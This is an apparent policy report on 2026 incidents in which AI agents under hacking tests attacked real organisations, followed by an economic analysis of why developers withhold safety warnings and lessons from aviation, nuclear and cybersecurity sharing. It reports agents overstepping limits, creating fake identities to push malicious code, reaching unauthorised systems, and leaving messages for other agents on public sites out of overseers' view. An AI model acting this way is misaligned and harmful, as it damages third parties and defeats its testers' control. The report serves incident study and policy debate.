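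Hugging Face also tried to use the leading developers' models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face a place in a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. That access, like a confidentiality agreement, is most useful if a company has it before an attack.

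### A real finding on a Friday

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its old tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the announcement as the reason for the search. By Friday Anthropic had found three incidents. On Monday it told the contractor that ran the tests, and it tried to contact the three victims. At first it could reach only two, and neither had noticed the break-in.

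One of the models involved was Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Anthropic discovered this on Friday 24 July. The next day, agents in a UK AISI test began taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and they continued until Tuesday. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

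UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a warning about badly sealed test networks would not have helped. But if Anthropic had called on Friday to warn it about Mythos 5, the institute could have cut off the access or had someone watch the agents over the weekend. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a call. The company would have had to make it within hours, on preliminary evidence, while it was still working out whom its models had attacked.

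The call might not have changed anything. UK AISI could already have read OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate case the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped a test and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. UK AISI later acknowledged that it had not reconsidered its approach to internet access quickly enough as models improved. Still, people are more likely to act on a call about the model they are running that day than on news about another company's model.

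OpenAI's knowledge of the message board could have helped too. During the UK test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A tester who knew that OpenAI's agents had done something similar in May might have checked for this from the start.

UK AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its own alarm going off on Tuesday morning, and published its report a week later.

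### One contractor, four developers

One company, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies, as well as one of OpenAI's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all blamed a configuration error involving Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular confirmed that Meta's case came from the same fault as Anthropic's.

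In these cases, one developer's warning could easily have helped another, because the recipient only needed to check whether its test network was connected to the internet. The earliest known case was Anthropic's in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, so it couldn't warn anyone before then. If Anthropic had noticed it in January and Irregular had checked its other customers' tests, Anthropic could probably have avoided its later incidents. Google could also have avoided its three break-ins in May, assuming they had the same cause.

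Other cases emerged soon after Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testers had identified incidents involving its models. CyberScoop names the testers as UK AISI and Irregular. Meta confirmed its own case the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), after The Information broke the story. Irregular may have checked its other customers' tests after hearing from Anthropic, which would explain this sequence. The companies' public statements don't confirm this, and OpenAI and Meta may have started their own searches after reading Anthropic's post.

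A shared contractor is well placed to pass on warnings because it already has contacts and contracts with each customer. But it may not be free to tell one customer about another's confidential tests, and it could lose business by admitting a fault. Developers could address both problems by requiring contractors to tell all their customers about a fault in a shared test environment within a day, without naming the customer that found it.

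Anthropic has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should check that the network is sealed before every test, make sure the task is solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor it in real time. Contractors that adopt these practices for Anthropic may well use them for its rivals too. The list doesn't ask contractors to warn their other customers when something goes wrong.

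### What others learned from the announcements

Anthropic is the only developer to have publicly said that a rival's disclosure prompted its search. The search missed the January case, which shows the limits of searching quickly. In the wider search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and that some were reckless. It blamed the error partly on its wish to publish quickly. Another developer that read only the July post might have sealed its test networks without changing its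 training. Publishing early was still right because it let other developers check their networks immediately, but they also needed the correction, which came 41 days later.

Other developers can also use detailed disclosures to build new tests. Anthropic used OpenAI's published account to build a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face attack. In another simulation, of a hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's real attack so that others could study it.

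There is no documented use of the FMF's channel in any of these cases, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed its sharing agreement. They may have used it without disclosing it. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. This suggests they had not already received the details privately, but some may work for companies outside the FMF. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement.

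A channel limited to developers would also have missed many of the victims. In September, the outside researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public code library, in May. A week earlier, they and a fourth researcher had revealed that agents were exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had edited them too. Willison dates the first of those edits to 12 May, almost five months before the public heard about them.

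OpenAI (2026) had said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. That may be true of the RubyGems and wiki cases, but organisations with agents on their servers would want to know even about a minor case, and the organisations affected here depended on strangers to tell them.

### Will investigations keep companies quiet?

Google's case shows what a company may do when it expects little benefit from disclosure. Google knew in July that its model had entered three companies' systems, but confirmed this only when The Wall Street Journal asked in September. It argued that the cases didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. But Irregular's other customers could have used the news in July. A private warning would have been enough for them and would have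 spared Google public embarrassment.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more open, and regulators have since given them more attention. In October, TNW reported, citing Euronews, that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European regulators will depend even more on what companies choose to tell them.

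A lawyer at another developer could look at this and advise saying as little as possible. OpenAI took a legal risk even before the Commission got involved. When OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face had already filed a complaint with law enforcement agencies, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent and praised OpenAI's cooperation, but companies can't count on every victim to react so generously.

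However, keeping quiet did not keep incidents secret for long in 2026. Reporters uncovered the cases at Meta and Google, and outside researchers found the attack on RubyGems. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have attracted the Commission's attention because their incidents were more serious, not because they were more candid. The investigations are too recent to have had a visible effect on disclosure.

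American lawmakers have proposed making disclosure compulsory, but one of their bills would not have covered these cases. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI evading human control. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain severe events that happen outside structured testing. Every case in the table of dates happened during a test. A letter about Meta's incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal disclosure rules that cover testing.

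Mandatory reports would make it harder to do what Google did, but companies might limit them to the bare facts. Rivals learned most from the details that OpenAI and Anthropic published voluntarily, such as the agents' messages and Mythos 5's transcript. The Commission could protect that openness by penalising poor containment but reducing the penalty for companies that promptly warned others. It would also have to examine companies whose incidents came out through the press as closely as those that disclosed their own, or companies would still be safer staying silent.

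## Why do competitors hold safety findings back?

A developer that warns a rival bears the costs, while most of the benefit goes to the rival and the public. Staying silent can therefore be more profitable, even for a company that takes the danger seriously. A company has more reason to share if it expects useful warnings in return, and it can expect more of them the longer it thinks the competition will last.

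### The price of a warning

Suppose developer A has made the Friday finding and is deciding whether to warn developer B. If A considers only its own interests, it shares the finding when

*G* + *F* > *L* + *J* + *R*

The amounts in the table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | A's own gain from a lower risk of an accident at B | 60 |
| *F* | Value today of the warnings A expects to receive later | 0 |
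| *L* | Lost lead, because the warning also helps B compete | 45 |
| *J* | Legal risk, including fear of antitrust action | 45 |
| *R* | Harm to A's reputation from admitting a fault | 10 |

The warning lowers the chance of a serious accident at B by two percentage points. Such an accident would cost B $10 billion. It would also cost A $3 billion, because frightened customers and new regulations would affect the whole industry. The warning is therefore worth $200 million to B and $60 million to A. Sending it costs A $100 million, so A would lose $40 million. The two companies together would gain $160 million and the public would be safer, but A stays silent.

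The result reverses if the finding contains nothing that helps B compete. *L* then falls from 45 to 0, the warning costs A $55 million, and A gains $5 million by sending it. This may be why FMF members exchange jailbreaks, which give away little of the sender's lead. A safe harbor that reduced *J* to zero would also reverse the result.

*G* can also be negative. If an accident at B would send B's customers to A, A would have a reason to stay silent even if warnings cost nothing.

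### Expecting warnings in return

Now suppose each company makes one such finding every year. If both share, each loses $40 million on the warning it sends and gains $200 million from the one it receives, a net gain of $160 million. A could withhold its finding one year and still receive B's, gaining $200 million. But B would then stop sharing, and A would gain nothing in later years.

A's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of $1 of benefit next year. If A would accept 80 cents now in place of a dollar next year, δ is 0.8. Sharing every year is worth $160 million/(1 − δ), or $800 million when δ is 0.8, while withholding is worth $200 million. Sharing pays as long as δ is at least 0.2, which is the net cost of giving a warning ($40 million) divided by the value of receiving one ($200 million).

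A company's δ can be low because it is impatient or because it doubts next year's warnings will matter. Suppose both companies expect AI to automate AI research soon and settle the race, and see only a 15% chance that they will still need each other's warnings next year. Then δ is at most 0.15, and withholding is the better choice. A lead may also be worth more near the end of a race. If *L* rises from 45 to 145, sharing is the better choice only when δ is at least 0.7.

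| Lost lead per warning ($ million) | δ | Value of sharing every year ($ million) | Value of withholding ($ million) | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.8 | 800 | 200 | Share |
| 45 | 0.15 | 188 | 200 | Withhold |
| 145 | 0.8 | 300 | 200 | Share |
| 145 | 0.6 | 150 | 200 | Withhold |

If the companies knew which year would be the last, they might never start sharing. Neither would share in the final year, because no warning could come in return. They would then have nothing to lose by withholding in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

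The threat to stop sharing also works only if B notices that A has withheld something. In the third row of the table, if B took two years to notice, A would receive two free warnings worth $360 million in today's terms, and withholding would beat sharing. Rivals often can't tell what a company has withheld. Google, for example, said nothing for weeks about its model's break-ins.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied the related problem of whether two competing firms would slow AI development to a safe pace. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can go slowly as long as the other does, and threaten to race if the other speeds up.

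This restraint is easier to sustain when firms are patient and when the risk of disaster is higher. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a firm whose rival kept racing earned 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate if it slowed down and 0.3448 if it raced too. With the same settings, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 if both held back.

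Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay. An evaluator that checked whether a developer had passed on its safety findings could likewise help others learn sooner if it was holding them back.

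### Why promises should come early

Companies should find it easiest to agree to share safety findings while none of them knows who will be ahead when a danger appears, because any of them might need the warning. Once a company has a clear lead, it may expect to give more than it receives, so it has less reason to join an agreement.

An early agreement also has to hold even if δ later falls. The FMF's voluntary agreement would do little to restrain a company that thought it was about to win, but a penalty could do more. In the first example, A would share without expecting anything in return if it were certain to face a penalty of more than $40 million for withholding. If A had only a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $160 million.

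*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes an early promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The model predicts that cooperation will collapse at exactly that stage of the race. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival met the description, and the promise includes no penalty for breaking it.

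### What the model leaves out

People inside companies don't always act on the company's commercial interests. A researcher may warn a former colleague at a rival out of friendship or concern about the danger. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the three leading AI companies were all founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and that the values of leaders and staff may lead to more safety research than commercial incentives would.

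Regulation can change the amounts in the model or remove the choice, although current reporting laws don't require developers to warn each other. The model also assumes that A loses nothing by staying silent. If B had a disaster and investigators discovered that A had known about the fault for months, A could face lawsuits and public anger. Because of that risk, A's lawyers might recommend sending the warning.

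Commercial incentives can still produce some investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier might spend too little, because it received only part of the benefit its spending created for them. A developer has even less incentive to warn a rival, since it can't charge for any of the benefit. Tsoy's model covers smaller failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and excludes catastrophic risks.

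### Does sharing replace security spending?

Economists studied the same problem in computer security two decades ago. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect a set of data. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security, but each extra dollar helps less. If the other firm shares what it has learned, part of the other firm's spending also lowers that chance. The economists assumed that a breach at one firm neither helps nor harms the other, which removes most of the competitive motives for secrecy.

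In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of useful information from the partner replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million on its own, and sharing gives each the benefit of half the other's spending. Each then spends about $6.7 million and gets $3.3 million worth of information from its partner. Both have the same protection as before for a third less money. In other versions, protection can rise or fall. In one of the paper's examples, a firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, although its total expected costs still go down.

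These results assume that someone makes the firms share. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm decide how much to share, the only stable outcome was that neither shared anything. If firm A shares more, firm B needs less security of its own and spends less on it, so B has less knowledge to share with A. Firms can therefore hold back even if they have no lead or reputation to lose. If an AI developer sent a rival its best safety tests, the rival might shrink its own testing team and have fewer findings to offer in return.

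Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member of a sharing organisation for other members' actual losses. In return, each member would receive a fixed payment equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm would then lose money if its silence led to a breach elsewhere. But the organiser would have to know how much each member could lose and how well its security worked. For a flaw that makes models deceive their testers, nobody could estimate either with much confidence.

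Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached more hopeful conclusions by including customers. In their model, two firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then compete on price. A firm that shares information risks a leak that would scare off its customers. But customers trust a firm more if they know its competitor is helping it prevent breaches. When this second effect is strong enough, more sharing or spending by either firm leads both firms to do more of each.

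They also found that firms share more when their products are close substitutes. Sharing increases demand for the competitor's product, which lets the competitor raise its price and makes it easier for the sharing firm to raise its own. Larger firms share more because they sell more and so gain more from customers' confidence. If one firm commits to sharing before the other joins, both share more than if they decide at the same time, which is another argument for early promises.

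These results depend on the assumptions. If sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares. If shared knowledge lowers a competitor's cost per sale, that competitor may cut prices, which weakens the incentive to share. Even when the firms share, they share less than would be best for society.

Neither paper tests its model against data on how firms behave, and both call for such studies. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Frontier developers probably fit the pessimistic model better for now. Customers can't reward a developer for sharing if they don't know about it, and the FMF doesn't publish how much its members share. A warning about a training method may also help a rival build a better or cheaper model, as in the case where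 shared knowledge lowers a competitor's costs.

### How aviation got pilots to report mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place, and everyone on board died. The accident led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to set up a national reporting system, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

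The FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. So it asked NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent voluntary reports to the system since April 1976.

At least two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may call the reporter for more details. They then remove everything that could identify anyone, return the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the analysts from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines.

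Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions are met:

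- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Some alerts lead to small repairs. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that marked a stretch of pavement as off limits to pilots. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

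These numbers show that people use the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, which NASA calls "unknowable". Some pilots may report mainly to protect their licences. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. It also can't order anyone to fix a problem.

Collecting reports is also of little use if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that data had shown repeated close encounters there, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not analysed them sufficiently or acted in time. Investigators also partly blamed poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop.

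A similar system for AI would reduce *J* and *R*, the model's terms for legal and reputational harm. Removing names would work well for warnings about a jailbreak but less well for warnings about a training method, because so few frontier developers exist that a rival could probably guess the sender. Protection from penalties would be harder to arrange, since American states, federal agencies and the EU would each have to grant it.

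The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from individuals, so pilots can report even if their airline sees no benefit in it. A similar system for AI could let developers' staff do the same, but only if the law protected those whose contracts require secrecy.

### How the nuclear industry put pressure on its members

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could end public support for all of them. INPO inspects each member using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. It reports the results privately to the company's senior managers, who then face pressure from their peers to fix problems. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so poor performance costs companies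 money. INPO also collects reports of malfunctions and near misses and sends the lessons to other plants.

In the model's terms, INPO increases the penalty for staying silent, rather than making it less risky to speak up as ASRS does. Its inspectors can discover what a plant has failed to report, which rivals might not notice. But INPO's ratings aren't public, and federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1979, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

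*L* was not large in either system. An airline loses no customers to a competitor by warning it about a confusing airport approach, and most nuclear plants in INPO's early years belonged to utilities with regional monopolies. But an AI developer whose dangerous training method is also its most valuable one could lose its lead by describing that method. Anonymity and legal protection would not make up for that loss, so the developer would probably share only if others paid it to share or penalised it for staying silent.

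## What have cybersecurity sharing centres achieved?

Cybersecurity sharing centres have made it routine for competitors to warn each other about attacks, sometimes within minutes. There is much less evidence that these warnings prevent attacks or limit the damage. Rival companies have also kept serious flaws secret for months while they prepared fixes together, but in three of the best-known cases the details came out earlier than planned.

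### From one bank to the next

In May 1998, a directive from President Bill Clinton on protecting critical infrastructure encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Financial firms launched theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It is a nonprofit funded and governed by its members, which now include thousands of banks, insurers and other firms.

Suppose a bank's security staff find an email attachment that steals passwords. They send FS-ISAC the sender's address, the website that receives the passwords, and the attachment's hash, a short code that identifies a file. They leave out customers' names and can ask FS-ISAC to withhold the bank's name. FS-ISAC's analysts compare the report with others, judge how serious the attack is, and send members an alert with advice. A second bank can then search its computers for files that match the hash and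 block the website.

Software can do much of this sharing without anyone reading a message. Organisations describe threats in a common format called STIX, and a protocol called TAXII carries the descriptions between their computers. A bank that trusts the feed can let its firewall block every website it lists. Mistakes spread just as fast, so one wrong entry could lead many banks to block an innocent business's website at once.

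The sender also attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits how far recipients may pass the warning on. British officials devised the protocol in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who else may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Nobody except the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
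| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

In the Friday example, Amber+Strict would let the rival's engineers test their own model but not tell the company's customers. But the labels depend on trust, and they restrict only who sees a warning, not what a recipient does with it. Banks rarely need limits on use, because the address of a malicious website won't help them compete for customers. The FMF's members do need such limits, which is why their agreement lists permitted uses.

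### Legal protection and its lapses

Companies worried for years that exchanging warnings with competitors could break antitrust law. In April 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce that law, stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate it. They reasoned that such information is technical and very different from prices, costs or business plans. This was only the agencies' view of the law, and it didn't prevent private lawsuits.

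Congress provided firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or CISA 2015, which shares its initials with the federal cybersecurity agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the first three of these protections:

- Companies that exchange threat information under the act face no antitrust liability for doing so. Price-fixing remains illegal.
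- Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing information in the way the act sets out, which includes removing personal details.
- Federal and state public-records laws don't apply to the shared information.
- Regulators can't use what a company shares with the government to take action against its lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.

Together these protections reduce much of the legal risk, *J*, that kept developer A silent in the model of incentives. The ban on regulatory use also addresses the FMF's fear that a warning given in confidence could lead to an investigation.

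The protections lapse unless Congress renews them. They expired at the end of September 2025, returned in mid-November, and lapsed again for a few days in early 2026. Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). That was still the deadline on 23 November, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

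Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes the law itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of which would also have covered the 2025 lapse retroactively.

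The House added a ten-year extension of the information-sharing law to its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version does not include one. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators at the start of November to keep the extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a simple extension. A change in the committee's leadership could break the deadlock in 2027, but Peters is retiring, so it is unclear who would take charge of the issue.

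The lapses do not appear to have caused a sharp drop in sharing, which suggests that companies do not share only because of the law. The Congressional Research Service had warned that private exchanges and the market for security services might collapse without the law. But Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He also noticed fewer alerts from the federal cybersecurity agency, which he blamed on cuts to its funding and staff.

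This is one person's impression, and his members had joined before the law expired. The lapses were also short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection. Still, it makes sense that established partners would keep talking while newcomers waited. If so, legal certainty would matter more to small AI developers outside the FMF than to the six companies already in it.

### Did the warnings stop attacks?

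The US government has its own feed, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). An organisation signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The feed then automatically delivers indicators, such as malicious web addresses. Members can send indicators back, but most come from government agencies.

The agency running AIS reported that the number of federal participants grew by more than 15% and the number of other participants by 13% during 2019 and 2020. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). Membership figures also don't show whether participants use the information, because an organisation can easily join a feed and ignore what arrives.

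The inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of AIS participants had also fallen by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. According to The Record, most of the drop in indicators came from one key federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. The inspector general also criticised the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply data. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that use of the service was at its lowest since 2017.

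In September 2025, just before the law first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA was meeting the law's requirements but had no final plan for running AIS afterwards. A network can therefore comply with the law while few people use it. It can also depend heavily on one contributor. This is a danger for the FMF because a single member may produce many of its best findings.

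None of these figures measures how many attacks sharing prevented. A joint review by several departments' inspectors general, which Mondaq summarises, judged the process of sharing under the 2015 law adequate but found that barriers remained.

FS-ISAC's best-known test was a series of attacks in 2012 and 2013 that flooded American banks' websites with traffic. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians and counted 46 victims, mostly financial firms, over 176 days of attacks. Banks used FS-ISAC to share the addresses of attacking machines and the defences that had worked. Participants believed this helped banks that were attacked later. The sharing may have shortened some outages, but the attacks continued for months, and participants' accounts can't show what would have happened without it.

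*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) offers better evidence. It examined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer network that attracted more than 4,000 members and published a list of malicious websites. The coalition mostly collected information that security companies already had. Existing detection services already knew of 58% of the websites when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of those that exploited the pandemic. The coalition added most when it concentrated on a new threat, but few of its listings concerned one. The study measured how new the warnings were, so it still can't show how many people avoided an attack.

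### Keeping a shared flaw secret

An indicator helps defenders recognise an attack, but a flaw in widely used technology has to be fixed. Companies often prepare the fix under an embargo, an agreed period during which those told of the flaw keep it secret. The three cases below resemble the Friday finding more closely than a bank's warning does, because several organisations had to act on the same weakness.

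| | DNS flaw, 2008 | Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | PHP flaws, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told early | Leading makers of DNS software | Intel, AMD and Arm, then large software and cloud companies | PHP's maintainers, then close to 100 vendors and several governments |
| Time to public release | 99 days from the makers' first meeting | 216 days from Google's report | 71 days from the August reports |
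| What leaked | The method of attack, 13 days after the fix | Signs of the repair, which brought disclosure forward six days | The flaws' catalogue numbers, a video and early copies of the fix |
| Left out | Most organisations running DNS servers | Smaller cloud companies, some operating-system developers, the US government | Most website operators; users of versions too old for a fix |

The periods run from the first report or meeting, so many of those told early had much less time.

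DNS converts website names into numerical addresses. A DNS server accepted an answer if it carried the right identification number, one of 65,536 possibilities. The researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make a server send queries repeatedly, so that an attacker could keep guessing until one forged answer matched. The attacker could then send everyone who used that server to a fake website. Sixteen specialists met at Microsoft on 31 March 2008 to plan the repair, and the makers of DNS software released it together on 8 July.

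The repair made servers vary another number, which raised the possible combinations to as many as four billion. It made all guessing harder, so it did not reveal Kaminsky's trick. He asked other researchers not to speculate until he explained it in August, but one of them guessed it publicly on 21 July. A security company that already knew the details then accidentally published a confirmation. Server operators who first heard of the problem on 8 July had 13 days to install the repair before attackers could read how to exploit it.

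The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown most closely resemble the Friday finding. Processors run faster by predicting which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. Researchers discovered that this leaves traces a program can use to work out other programs' secrets, such as passwords. Competing chipmakers all used the technique, and it was valuable to them, as a dangerous training method might be to AI developers. Some of the fixes slowed computers.

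Google reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies planned to announce it on 9 January 2018. But programmers had to change Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Outsiders noticed that one change was unusually urgent and barely explained, and they worked out the likely cause. After press reports, the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government beforehand because it knew of no attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

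### The PHP repair

In 2026, AI made it harder to keep a flaw secret. By some estimates, about 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this flaw, or a second, related one, to run their own code on the website's server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first flaw to 2024, when a developer noticed early signs of it. The security team had several possible repairs, but each had drawbacks and the team could not reach a consensus on any. Work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that the flaw was far more serious than the team had realised, and fixing it became the foundation's top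 priority. As with OpenAI's message board, the longest delay came before the insiders understood the problem's urgency. The security team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October, describes a two-month effort by maintainers, researchers and security companies to deal with two flaws in PHP. Calif had found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz had independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protection for websites in advance.

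The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies continued to spread after it deleted the original, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It could not release the fix sooner because distributors were still packaging it.

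One distributor, Chainguard, published its repaired version at 07:41 that morning, so attackers could study the repair while most websites had no access to it. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by saying that several security vendors had confirmed attacks, that much was already public, and that anyone could download Chainguard's version. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing, without success. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the release, but an attempt doesn't show whether Lorenc or Adermann was right.

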